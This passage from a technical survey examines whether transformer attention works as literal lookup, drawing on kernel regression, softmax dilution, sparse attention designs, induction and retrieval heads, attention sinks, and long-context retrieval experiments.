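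The values of β and the key length matter as much as the exponent. A transformer head with d = 64 uses β = 1/8. If the entries of its keys are independent with variance 1, as in the usual argument for dividing by √d, the keys have a length of about 8, a third of the length in the example. The theorem's conditions fail at these values, so its guarantee does not apply. Training can make the keys longer, but it does not ensure that they are spread out like random vectors, and related tokens may well have similar keys.

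The network can settle on a blend of similar stored patterns. Suppose it stores (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), and starts at (1, 0). With β = 5, the first update moves the state to about (0.95, 0.16), and further updates take it to (0.9, 0.3), a vector halfway between the two similar patterns that the network never stored. With β = 20, the state stays at about (1.00, 0.01), so the network recalls the pattern almost perfectly.

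Ramsauer and colleagues call a blend of similar patterns a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, the network settles near the average of everything it stores. The researchers looked for these cases in trained BERT models by counting the fewest tokens that together received 90% of a head's weight. Many heads in the lower layers spread that weight over more than half the tokens in the sequence, while some in the middle layers put it on no more than one token in 32. The Hopfield account covers both precise recall and broad averaging, so by itself it doesn't favour calling attention lookup.

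### Attention as statistical estimation

Suppose several weather stations have recorded the temperature, and someone wants to estimate it at a place between them. A simple method is to average the readings and give nearby stations more weight. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and the kernel K is the function that turns distance into weight. For a query q and stored pairs (kᵢ, vᵢ), the estimate is

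v̂(q) = Σᵢ K(kᵢ − q) vᵢ / Σⱼ K(kⱼ − q)

Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show how this becomes attention. They use the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖u‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If queries and keys all have length 1, then ‖k − q‖² = 2 − 2k·q, so the weight on a pair is

exp(−1/h²) · exp(k·q/h²)

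The first factor is the same for every pair and cancels when the weights are normalised. What remains is softmax with β = 1/h².

In an ordinary transformer, keys differ in length, so attention is a Gaussian kernel with each weight multiplied by exp(‖k‖²/2h²), which gives longer keys more weight whatever the query. Santos and colleagues avoid this complication by working with Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer that normalises its keys and also uses them as queries.

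Kernel regression is meant to return an average. When it estimates the temperature at a place with no weather station, there is no stored reading for that place to return. Even at a station, averaging in readings from neighbouring stations can reduce the error if the instruments are noisy. Translating "the man" in Bahdanau and colleagues' example similarly required information from both words at once.

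### How one formula supports both accounts

Both derivations are correct, because they describe the same calculation and differ only in what they count as an error. In recall, the right output is a stored value, so mixing in anything else is an error. In estimation, the right output is the value expected at the query, which may not be stored. Gershman and colleagues similarly note that perfect matching isn't the goal if a memory has to generalise to new inputs.

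The bandwidth determines how far the two accounts disagree. Suppose two stations 10 km apart read 10°C and 20°C, and we want to estimate the temperature at a point between them, 4 km from the colder one. With a bandwidth of h = 1 km, the estimate is 10.0°C, the nearest station's reading. With h = 5 km, it is 14.0°C, which neither station recorded. The same formula and stored data therefore give a lookup at the narrow bandwidth and an interpolation at the wide one.

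Whether attention is lookup depends on how a head distributes its weight, which the formula alone doesn't determine. Putting 99% of the weight on one token is lookup by any practical standard, but spreading it over half the sequence is not. The same head can do both on different inputs.

Attention also differs from lookup in that it loses the number of matches, however sharp its weights are. A database search can return a count of four matches, but attention weights sum to one, so four identical matches get a quarter each and the output is the same as for a single match. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) illustrates this with the card game SET, in which a player looks for cards that complete a set with the card in hand. In the example, four pairs of cards on the table complete a set, and softmax gives each pair about a quarter of the weight. Mohsenvand's own layer keeps both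 the best match and the number of matches tied with it.

### How extra items dilute a match

Softmax gives every item some weight, so the correct match has to outweigh all the others together. Suppose there are n items, and the match leads each of the others by a score of Δ. Its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

Setting this to 90% gives Δ = ln(9(n − 1)). The table shows the lead needed for several values of n, and the weight a match receives if its lead stays at 9.1.

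| Items | Lead needed for 90% of the weight | Weight with a lead of 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.9% |

To keep the same weight, the top-scoring item needs a lead about 2.3 larger each time the number of items, n, grows tenfold. The lead can't keep growing if the scores stay within fixed limits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that in that case every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n. The result applies to any transformer head that attends to its whole input, as long as the vocabulary is finite.

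The theorem concerns unlimited growth, though, and real contexts are finite. In a head with d = 64, a lead of 16 in the scaled scores means a difference of 128 between the dot products. A query and a key that point the same way produce this difference if each has length 11.3 and all the other keys are perpendicular to the query. That length is only about 40% greater than that of vectors whose entries have variance 1. A lookup can therefore still work among a million unrelated tokens. Tokens that nearly match are a bigger problem, because the correct token's score exceeds theirs by much less.

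Mohsenvand shows that dilution can spoil an otherwise correct search. A network learned to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16, using soft weights to count the rivals that outrank each item. On sets of 4,096 it was right only 42% of the time. With the same trained parameters but a hard count, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size, so the errors came from the soft count and not from the learned comparisons.

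A test on SET varied the sharpness gradually. Models trained on tables of eight cards got 72.0% right on tables of 364. Multiplying their attention scores by two, four and eight raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and a hard read reached 99.8%. These are small artificial tasks, and a hard read doesn't remove every error. Some of Mohsenvand's softmax networks computed priorities with errors of a few thousandths of the range, which made no difference among 16 items but often changed the winner among thousands.

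Other functions can replace softmax and give weak matches a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the rest sum to one. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, the threshold is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0, which is a hard lookup. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so close matches still blend. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives a formula which implies that a single match scoring 1 above the next-best item gets all the weight under sparsemax, however many items there are.

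Santos and colleagues show that sparsemax and related functions are also forms of kernel regression, with kernels that fall to zero at a certain distance. They trained small models to recall associations in sequences of length 64 and tested them on longer ones. At 16 times that length, a model that applied softmax to only the 32 best matches was right 68% of the time, and a model that used a milder variant of sparsemax was right 89% of the time. At 64 times the length, they were right 5% and 25% of the time. The advantage was much smaller in ordinary language modelling, where most of the functions did about equally well in 12-layer models.

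### Adding all the pairs into one matrix

Linear attention blends its pairs when it stores them, before any query arrives, by adding them all to the matrix M = Σ kᵢᵀvᵢ described earlier. Each term is a grid of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. For keys of 12 numbers and values of 32, M therefore has 384 entries, whether it holds three pairs or three thousand. If the query equals the stored key kⱼ and that key has length 1, the read returns

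kⱼM = vⱼ + Σ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vᵢ

where the sum covers all the other pairs. The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference. For random keys of length 1 with d numbers each, the squared dot product of two keys averages 1/d. With about d other pairs in the matrix, the interference is therefore typically as large as the correct value, and a head with 12-number keys runs into trouble after roughly 12 pairs. A learned memory like the one in Titans can overwrite old content to reduce the interference, but its store still has a fixed size.

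Softmax attention has the same form with a much bigger matrix. Liu, Bai and Bouganis (2025), in *GatedFWA*, write it with a function φ that turns each query and key into a longer vector, such that

φ(q)·φ(k) = exp(q·k/√d)

The exponential is the infinite series 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, where s = q·k/√d. The s² term requires all products of two entries of the key, the s³ term requires all products of three, and so on. φ(k) must contain all these products, so it is infinitely long. The matrix Σ φ(kᵢ)ᵀvᵢ has enough rows to keep different keys apart, but no computer can store it. A transformer computes the same result from the keys and values in its cache.

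### A recall test with up to 512 pairs

A November 2026 experiment in *Direct access attention* compared these ways of storing pairs. Each trial presented up to 512 pairs of arbitrary words, such as "quartz" and "lantern", followed by 64 distracting words. The model then had to supply the partners of eight words from the pairs. The pairs changed in every trial, so a model could not learn them in training.

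The models had a single layer with 22 heads and keys of 12 numbers. All had the same number of parameters except a Mamba-type state-space model, a kind of recurrent network, which had slightly fewer. The table shows the share of correct answers. Its last column gives the number of arithmetic operations softmax attention needed per new token.

| Pairs | Softmax | Linear attention | State-space model | Direct access | Operations for softmax |
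|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 185,856 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 278,784 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 402,688 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 650,496 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1,146,112 |
| 512 | 1.000 | 0.340 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 2,137,344 |

Softmax attention made no errors, although every read was an average over the whole context. Linear attention always needed 16,896 operations, but its accuracy fell roughly where interference should limit it. With 22 heads of 12 numbers, it should hold about 264 entries. It stores an entry for each remaining token as well as for each pair, so 64 pairs produce 208 entries and 128 pairs produce 336. The state-space model was at chance with 64 or more pairs. Tripling its state raised accuracy at 64 pairs to 0.613, but it was still at chance at 128.

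Direct access attention comes closest to a literal lookup. It turns each key into a code of 12 numbers and uses only their signs, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible addresses per head. For example, a shorter code of (0.9, −0.4, 0.7) has the signs plus, minus, plus, which form the binary number 101, or cell 5. The model adds the value to that cell, and a query with the same signs reads from that cell without being compared with any stored key. This took 1,694 operations at every context length, about 1,260 times fewer than softmax attention with 512 pairs.

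A hard address provides no gradient for training, so the model starts with a soft version that spreads each item over all the cells. Once accuracy passes 90%, a penalty pushes each address towards a single cell. In a smaller model with this penalty from the start, the addresses settled on arbitrary cells and accuracy stayed at chance. After the full training, the soft and hard reads had the same accuracy to three decimal places for every number of pairs tested, so the learned average had in effect become a lookup. But even the hard version can return a blend, because a cell that holds several values returns their mean.

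The method takes little computation only when the model is in use. In one timing test, a training step took 17.9 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 for softmax attention. The table of cells also uses almost three times as much memory as the softmax cache for 512 pairs, though it doesn't grow with the text.

The task is also synthetic and favours exact addresses. Each question repeats a stored word exactly, whereas a question about a document may use different words from the passage that answers it. The models received the two words of a pair together, so they didn't have to link them themselves. The experiment left out DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule and would probably have done better than plain linear attention. The results show that the storage methods clearly differ in capacity, but they don't show that direct access would work in a large language model.

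### Selecting tokens before attention reads them

Several current language models combine a hard selection with a soft read. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes a model that first uses a small component, the indexer, to score every earlier token. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the score is

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ ReLU(qⱼ·kₛ)

where j runs over the indexer's heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The queries qⱼ, weights wⱼ and key kₛ belong to the indexer and are separate from those of the main attention. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and ordinary softmax attention reads only those.

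DeepSeek-AI added up the attention weights of all the main heads in a layer and trained the indexer to reproduce that distribution, at first with everything else frozen. It then trained the rest of the model to work with the tokens the indexer selected. Even at this stage, it did not train the indexer directly on errors in predicting the next token. The indexer still learns which tokens the model attends to, whereas RETRO's search was frozen and so did not learn from the model that used its results.

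Other models select in different ways. Ham, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention*, compare three of them:

| Model | What the indexer selects | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 single tokens | every layer |
| GLM-5.2 | 2,048 single tokens | every fourth layer |
| MiniMax-M3 | 16 blocks of 128 tokens, plus one nearby block | nearly every layer |

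All three keep the whole cache, so a token that one query skips remains available to the next. With a million tokens of context, selection cuts the cache read at each step by a factor of 6.6 to 32, but a single request still takes up 78 to 137 gigabytes.

The search also remains exhaustive. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer's total work still grows with the square of the sequence length, although each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention. *AttentionIndex* (2026) proposes an inverted-file index, which groups the keys so that a search can skip most of them. Like RETRO's approximate search, this search can miss some of the best matches.

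The selection step is a literal lookup, because it returns particular entries and gives every other token a weight of exactly zero. But the model then averages the selected tokens, and 2,048 tokens is about three pages of text. By the dilution formula, a match among 2,048 equal distractors would need a score lead of about 9.8 to get 90% of the weight, compared with 16.0 among a million. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the indexer is meant to keep the close competitors and drop the tokens that would have received little weight anyway. In a context of fewer than 2,048 tokens, the selection changes nothing.

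Leaving out the unselected tokens seems to do little harm. DeepSeek-AI found no substantial loss compared with an earlier version that used full attention but was otherwise the same, and the new version scored four points higher on one independent test of long contexts. In each layer, each query attends to less than 2% of a 128,000-token context. The many small weights that softmax gives to distant tokens therefore appear mostly unnecessary, which removes one reason to deny that attention is lookup. The model may still need an average over hundreds of the selected tokens rather than the content of one.

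Newer designs also combine the items themselves. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers compress the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, and the indexer then selects among the compressed entries. A small window of recent tokens stays uncompressed to preserve local detail. The indexer still makes a hard selection, but each entry it returns already combines several tokens.

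## Whether trained models use attention to look things up

The attention formula allows both lookup and broad averaging, so only experiments on trained models can show which one a head performs. Researchers measure how each head distributes its attention, then disable the heads that seem to look things up. If those heads do look things up, disabling them should harm answers that depend on the context more than answers that depend on knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

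### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. If a story introduces Ada Quill and later mentions "Ada" again, the head raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour (assume that each name is one token):

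1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The vector for "Quill" then also records that "Ada" came before it.
2. The induction head computes a query from the second "Ada" and finds the key that represents "comes after Ada", which belongs to "Quill".
3. The value for that entry represents "Quill" itself, so reading it makes the model more likely to predict "Quill".

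The key and the value therefore represent different words. Miller and colleagues' keys and values also came from different text, but those were made by hand, while here training produced the separation. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one.

To identify induction heads, researchers show a model the same random sequence twice. The sequence is random so that patterns learned from ordinary text don't help the model predict it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses sequences of 50 tokens. For each token in the second copy, researchers measure how much attention weight a head puts on the token that followed it in the first copy. The average of these weights is the head's induction score, and a head that always put all its weight there would score 1. Yin and Steinhardt treat the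 top 2% of heads as induction heads, a cutoff set by convention.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed, and disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced it. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

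Yin and Steinhardt tested the suggestion in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, for example, the output represents something like "name the capital". They disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy on such tasks then fell only about as much as when they disabled random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more.

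Induction heads still mattered more for the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens in models with more than 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same difference in roles, and that disabling induction heads had a larger effect on tokens later in the text.

A function vector summarises several examples instead of returning one of them, so learning a task from examples seems to depend mainly on something other than literal lookup. The two mechanisms are related, however, as Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start as induction heads during training and saw none change in the other direction.

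Induction heads matter most where the task is to continue a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial sequences. With all induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to use the sequence.

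### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy a requested passage (the needle) from the context to the output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them with about 600 needle-in-a-haystack tests per model. A head counts as copying a token if it gives its highest attention weight to that token in the needle and the model then outputs the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

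Wu and colleagues classed a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% had a score of zero. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle test score to below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did far less harm. In one test, the text contained a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With its retrieval heads disabled, the model gave a fluent answer about going to the beach, which was not based on the text.

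Disabling these heads also lowered F1 on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. Answers that the model gave directly from its own knowledge hardly changed. Step-by-step reasoning got worse, apparently because the model has to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps.

Newer counts are similar. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found 47 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 and 42 in Llama 2. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that retrieval heads made up 4.2% of the full-attention heads in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After further pretraining, the share rose to 7.3%, and all the original retrieval heads remained retrieval heads.

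A fixed list of retrieval heads understates how many heads take part. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads copied each token as a model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 copied at least once. Of the heads that copied at either of two consecutive steps, only 28% copied at both.

Disabling 20 of the active heads at each step reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, even though other retrieval heads became active and partly compensated. Some of this drop is due to the selection method, which picks the heads that have just attended to the token the model is about to output.

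Disabling a small set of retrieval heads doesn't always do clearly more damage than disabling random heads. *HeadMem* (2026) disabled 16 retrieval heads in each of two models and compared the results with those for 23 random sets of 16 heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the retrieval heads did more damage than disabling any of the random sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did more damage than only 20 of the 23, though disabling a larger set of 64 retrieval heads did more damage than disabling any of ten random sets of that size.

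### Tests based on theories of human memory

Tulving and Thomson's encoding specificity principle (1973) holds that people recall something best when the cues at recall overlap with those present when they learned it. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to attention, proposing that queries carry the cues, keys index stored items by those cues, and values hold the content. They tested seven models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

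In their first experiment, Dinh and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same structure and length but different answers, such as prompts about the native languages of two different people. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, values or both with those from the other prompt.

| What they replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Keys | The original answer in only about 30% to 40% of cases |
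| Values | The other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model |
| Keys and values | The other prompt's answer in every case |

Replacing the keys mostly made the models stop giving the right answer, while replacing the values made them give the other answer. This fits the idea that attention uses keys to find content and values to supply it.

The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. If both prompts end in the same word, the last token starts from the same vector in each. Giving it the other prompt's keys and values in every layer then reproduces the other prompt's computation, so the model has to give the other answer whatever roles keys and values play.

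In their second experiment, Dinh and colleagues used passages from well-known books that a model could continue word for word. They chose 20 keywords per book and set the keys for those words to zero, usually in one to four heads. In most of the models, this impaired recitation more than doing the same to random words. In OLMo 2, they did this in every head, and recitation fell sharply when they zeroed the keys for keywords but hardly at all when they zeroed those for random words.

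They conclude that keywords serve as the cues for recall, but one of their comparisons complicates this. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, an existing explanation method listed mostly common words, such as "had", "in" and "her". Lists from this method reduced recitation more than the keywords did, but they also damaged the models' writing more generally. The intervention also doesn't fully hide a word, because a key of zero gives a score of zero, and softmax still assigns that score some weight.

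Both experiments concern facts and books that the models learned in training. They are evidence about how attention helps a model recall what is in its weights, which may differ from how it finds a new fact in a document.

Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, start from a psychological model called Context Maintenance and Retrieval (CMR). It describes free recall, in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. In CMR, a slowly changing mental context accompanies the words, and recalling a word brings back the context from when the person studied it. Salvatore and Zhang derive the average of this restored context as

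Σ wᵢ cᵢ, with w = softmax(k c·cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the contexts from the study period, c is the context that prompted the recall, and k sets how reliably the best match wins. This is attention with the contexts as both keys and values. However, CMR restores one context at a time, and the blend appears only when we average over many possible recalls. Attention returns the blend on every read. The mapping therefore connects attention to the expected result of human recall rather than to a single act of recall.

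Salvatore and Zhang also fitted a recurrent network with attention, similar to Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model, to recall data from 171 people. The network matched the order and pattern of their recall more closely than CMR did, although CMR predicted better when there was less data to fit. This shows that attention can be useful in a model of human memory, but not how a transformer trained on ordinary text uses attention.

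Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave a similar task to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model saw 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. After recalling a word, people tend to recall its neighbours on both sides, with a slight preference for those that came later. Instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma instead favoured only the next word, while Llama showed almost no preference.

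Disabling 100 induction heads greatly weakened this tendency in the three models that had it, while disabling random heads often strengthened it. The models' behaviour on this task resembles literally continuing a sequence more than human free recall.

### Heads that put most of their weight on the first token

Most attention weight in large models goes to tokens that hold no relevant information. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker at the start of the text. By a separate measure, 80% of the model's heads give that token an average weight of more than 0.3. A token that attracts so much attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink.

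Sinks make sense if a head often has nothing useful to add. Softmax doesn't let the head give every token a weight of zero, but the head can put its weight on a token with a value vector close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the sink then acts as a gate. If the first token has weight a₀ and a value of almost zero, the head's output is approximately

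(1 − a₀) × (the average over all the other tokens)

With a₀ = 0.95, the head adds only a twentieth of what it would add without the sink.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. The first token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest, so the head works like a lookup that returns almost nothing when there is no match.

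They argue that sinks also stop tokens' vectors from becoming too similar after many layers of averaging. When they changed one word in a prompt from "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more without the start marker than with it.

Other results support the idea that many sink heads are inactive. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that disabling the heads with the strongest first-token sinks made little difference. Wu and colleagues found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token instead of the needle.

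Giving a model a separate place to put unused attention weight doesn't fully solve the problem. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test that added a trained sink to the ordinary tokens. The sink absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but other heads still relied on the first token, and MiniMax left the sink out of its final design.

Some attention sinks, however, do pass on information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them changed almost nothing. Others had values of ordinary length and sent the same information to many positions. The two kinds had similar attention patterns and could be told apart only by their values and effects.

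### Position, and what attention weights explain

Some heads choose tokens by position. Induction heads are the clearest case of content-based lookup in a transformer, but their search depends on information copied by an earlier head, which attends to the preceding token whatever it is.

Attention weights can also be a poor guide to what influences an answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights explain a model's output, and Dinh and colleagues describe the question as still open. One reason for doubt is that a weight shows only where a head reads, while the effect on the answer also depends on the value read there and on the matrix that turns it into the head's output.

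Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure both parts. For a token with attention weight a and value v, its contribution to the answer is

φ = a (u·Wv)

where W is the head's output matrix and u is the vector that the model uses to score the answer. In their illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One gives it a weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to the answer. The other gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. Someone who looked only at the weights would pick the wrong head.

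### How much of attention is lookup

The share of attention that lookup explains depends on whether one counts heads or attention weight. About one head in twenty regularly copies text from the context, and in Llama 3.1 8B nearly one in four does so at some point. In the prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, only about a fifth of the weight went to tokens other than the first, and some of that presumably went to position-based reads and broad averages.

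The sinks could be evidence of lookup if they mean "no match", as they do in the apostrophe head, but nobody has shown that most of them work this way. On present evidence, literal lookup is a small part of what attention does, but it accounts for much of a model's ability to quote its context. Literal lookup doesn't include heads that find relevant text without copying it.

### Matching by meaning

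Exact string matching is enough for some artificial recall tasks. In *MATCH*, Ma, Lo and colleagues (2026) limited a model's attention to nearby tokens and used exact string matching to add one short chunk from further back. On sequences of up to 512 tokens, the model's recall was as good as that of a model with full attention.

Questions about real documents often use different words from the passage that answers them. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, tests this case with needles that may share no words with the question. For instance, the text might place Yuki beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character has been to Paris. To answer "Yuki", a model has to connect the tower with the city.

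Gema and colleagues tested their method for finding attention heads on NoLiMa, using texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct wording and has a maximum of 1. The table shows how disabling 50 heads, about 4% of the total, affected Qwen3-8B.

| Heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 with the highest contribution to the answer | 0.000 |
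| 50 with the highest copying score | 0.292 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the copying heads did much less damage than disabling the heads with the highest contribution, so matching by meaning evidently depends largely on heads that the copying score misses. Disabling the highest-contribution heads also lowered accuracy on MuSiQue, the multi-hop test used for INTRA, from 55% to 8%, but left arithmetic and factual knowledge, such as which country Paris is in, intact.

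This method selects heads that push the model towards the right answer, so disabling them should lower the score even if they retrieve nothing. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that contributed strongly to the answer but drew mostly on text outside the needle. This had little effect, which suggests that the selected heads matter because they read the needle.

The results varied between models. In the largest Gemma 3 model, choosing heads by attention weight alone found more damaging ones.

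### Finding one document among 10,000

A needle usually has little in common with the surrounding text, so finding it is weak evidence of how well attention copes with thousands of similar passages. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* with collections of 500 to 10,000 documents, up to about a million tokens. They chose many of the documents to resemble the right answer to some question. Each document had a random four-digit code, and the model had to read the whole collection and output the code of the document that best answered a question.

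Their model, BlockSearch, has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on collections of 256 documents. They compared it with *MSA*, the 4-billion-parameter model with a memory of up to 100 million tokens, and with a separate retriever, built from the same base model, that represents each question and document by a single vector. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The last column gives the relative size of the right document's contribution to the attention output in BlockSearch's layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of the code.

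| Documents | BlockSearch | Separate retriever | *MSA* | Right document's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 70.2% | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 42.2% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 27.5% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 0.01 |

BlockSearch matched the separate retriever on small collections but failed almost completely at a million tokens. *MSA* declined steeply, although its results on needle tests were near-perfect. The score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training for the task, fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000.

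Some of this decline comes from the questions rather than from attention, since the separate retriever also did much worse on larger collections. On HotpotQA, which separates the two causes better, the retriever still found the right document among 10,000 for 79.5% of questions, while BlockSearch found it for 0.5%.

Gollapudi and colleagues trace the failure to the dilution of softmax weights described earlier. As the collection grew, the total attention output in layer 19 shrank by only 36%, but information from other documents almost entirely replaced information from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly. (INTRA had a related problem, since its scores could be used to find the evidence but not to determine which passage mattered more.) With 10,000 documents,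 the ranking mostly failed too, and at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8% of questions.

One remedy multiplies every attention score by s log N, where N is the number of documents and s is a trained number. If the right document scores Δ above all the others, its weight becomes

N^(sΔ) / (N^(sΔ) + N − 1) ≈ 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

The right document's weight stays high as N grows if sΔ is greater than 1. With 10,000 documents and a lead of 3, ordinary softmax gives the right document 0.2% of the weight. The new formula gives it about 93% with s = 0.43, its value at the start of training. With a lead of 2, that falls to about 22%, so the right document must still score well above the others. The method raised accuracy on MS MARCO from 0.2% to about 17%.

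The other remedy, routing, uses the attention scores in layer 16 to choose 256 documents, and later layers read only those. Accuracy rose to 18.8% on MS MARCO and 78.5% on HotpotQA, almost matching the separate retriever. This supports the diagnosis, because the model could use the right document once most of the others were removed. A trained sink raised accuracy on MS MARCO only to 2.5%. It can reduce a head's output when nothing matches well, but it can't make the right document stand out.

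With both the new scaling and routing, BlockSearch did better than the separate retriever on LIMIT, a test that depends on matching words and is hard for single-vector retrievers. Among 10,000 short biographies, it found a correct one for 13.5% of questions, compared with 2.9% for the retriever. With only 46 biographies, its score was 50.1%, so the two changes slow the drop in accuracy as the collection grows but don't prevent it.

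## Whether longer contexts make a separate memory unnecessary

BlockSearch had to pick one document out of thousands, but many practical collections are much smaller. Several months of conversations with an assistant, or the papers behind one project, may fit into a window of a million tokens. The simplest design for such a collection sends all of it with every question and relies on attention to find the relevant parts. A separate store supplies only a small part of the material for each question. Whichever design is called "memory", the practical question is which one answers better and how much each costs to run.

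A memory that stores extracted facts or summaries can lose information in two ways. A program has to choose what to keep before any question is asked, and the retriever can later miss something that was kept. A model that reads the whole text avoids both risks, but it has to process far more text for each question, irrelevant passages can make its answers worse, and the text has to fit in the context window. Keeping the text between sessions doesn't by itself require a retriever, because a saved transcript is enough.

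### One exact fact

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave language models a question and 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others came from a search for the same question. Most models did best when the right passage came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly with only the right passage and 56.1% with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than with no passages.

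"Lost in the Middle" also tested pure lookup by giving models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the wanted pair was in the worst position. Stating the wanted identifier before the list as well as after it raised that score to 100%. When the identifier is stated only after the list, the causal mask stops it from affecting the keys and values that the model computes for the list. Repeating the question hardly helped when models had to answer from Wikipedia passages.

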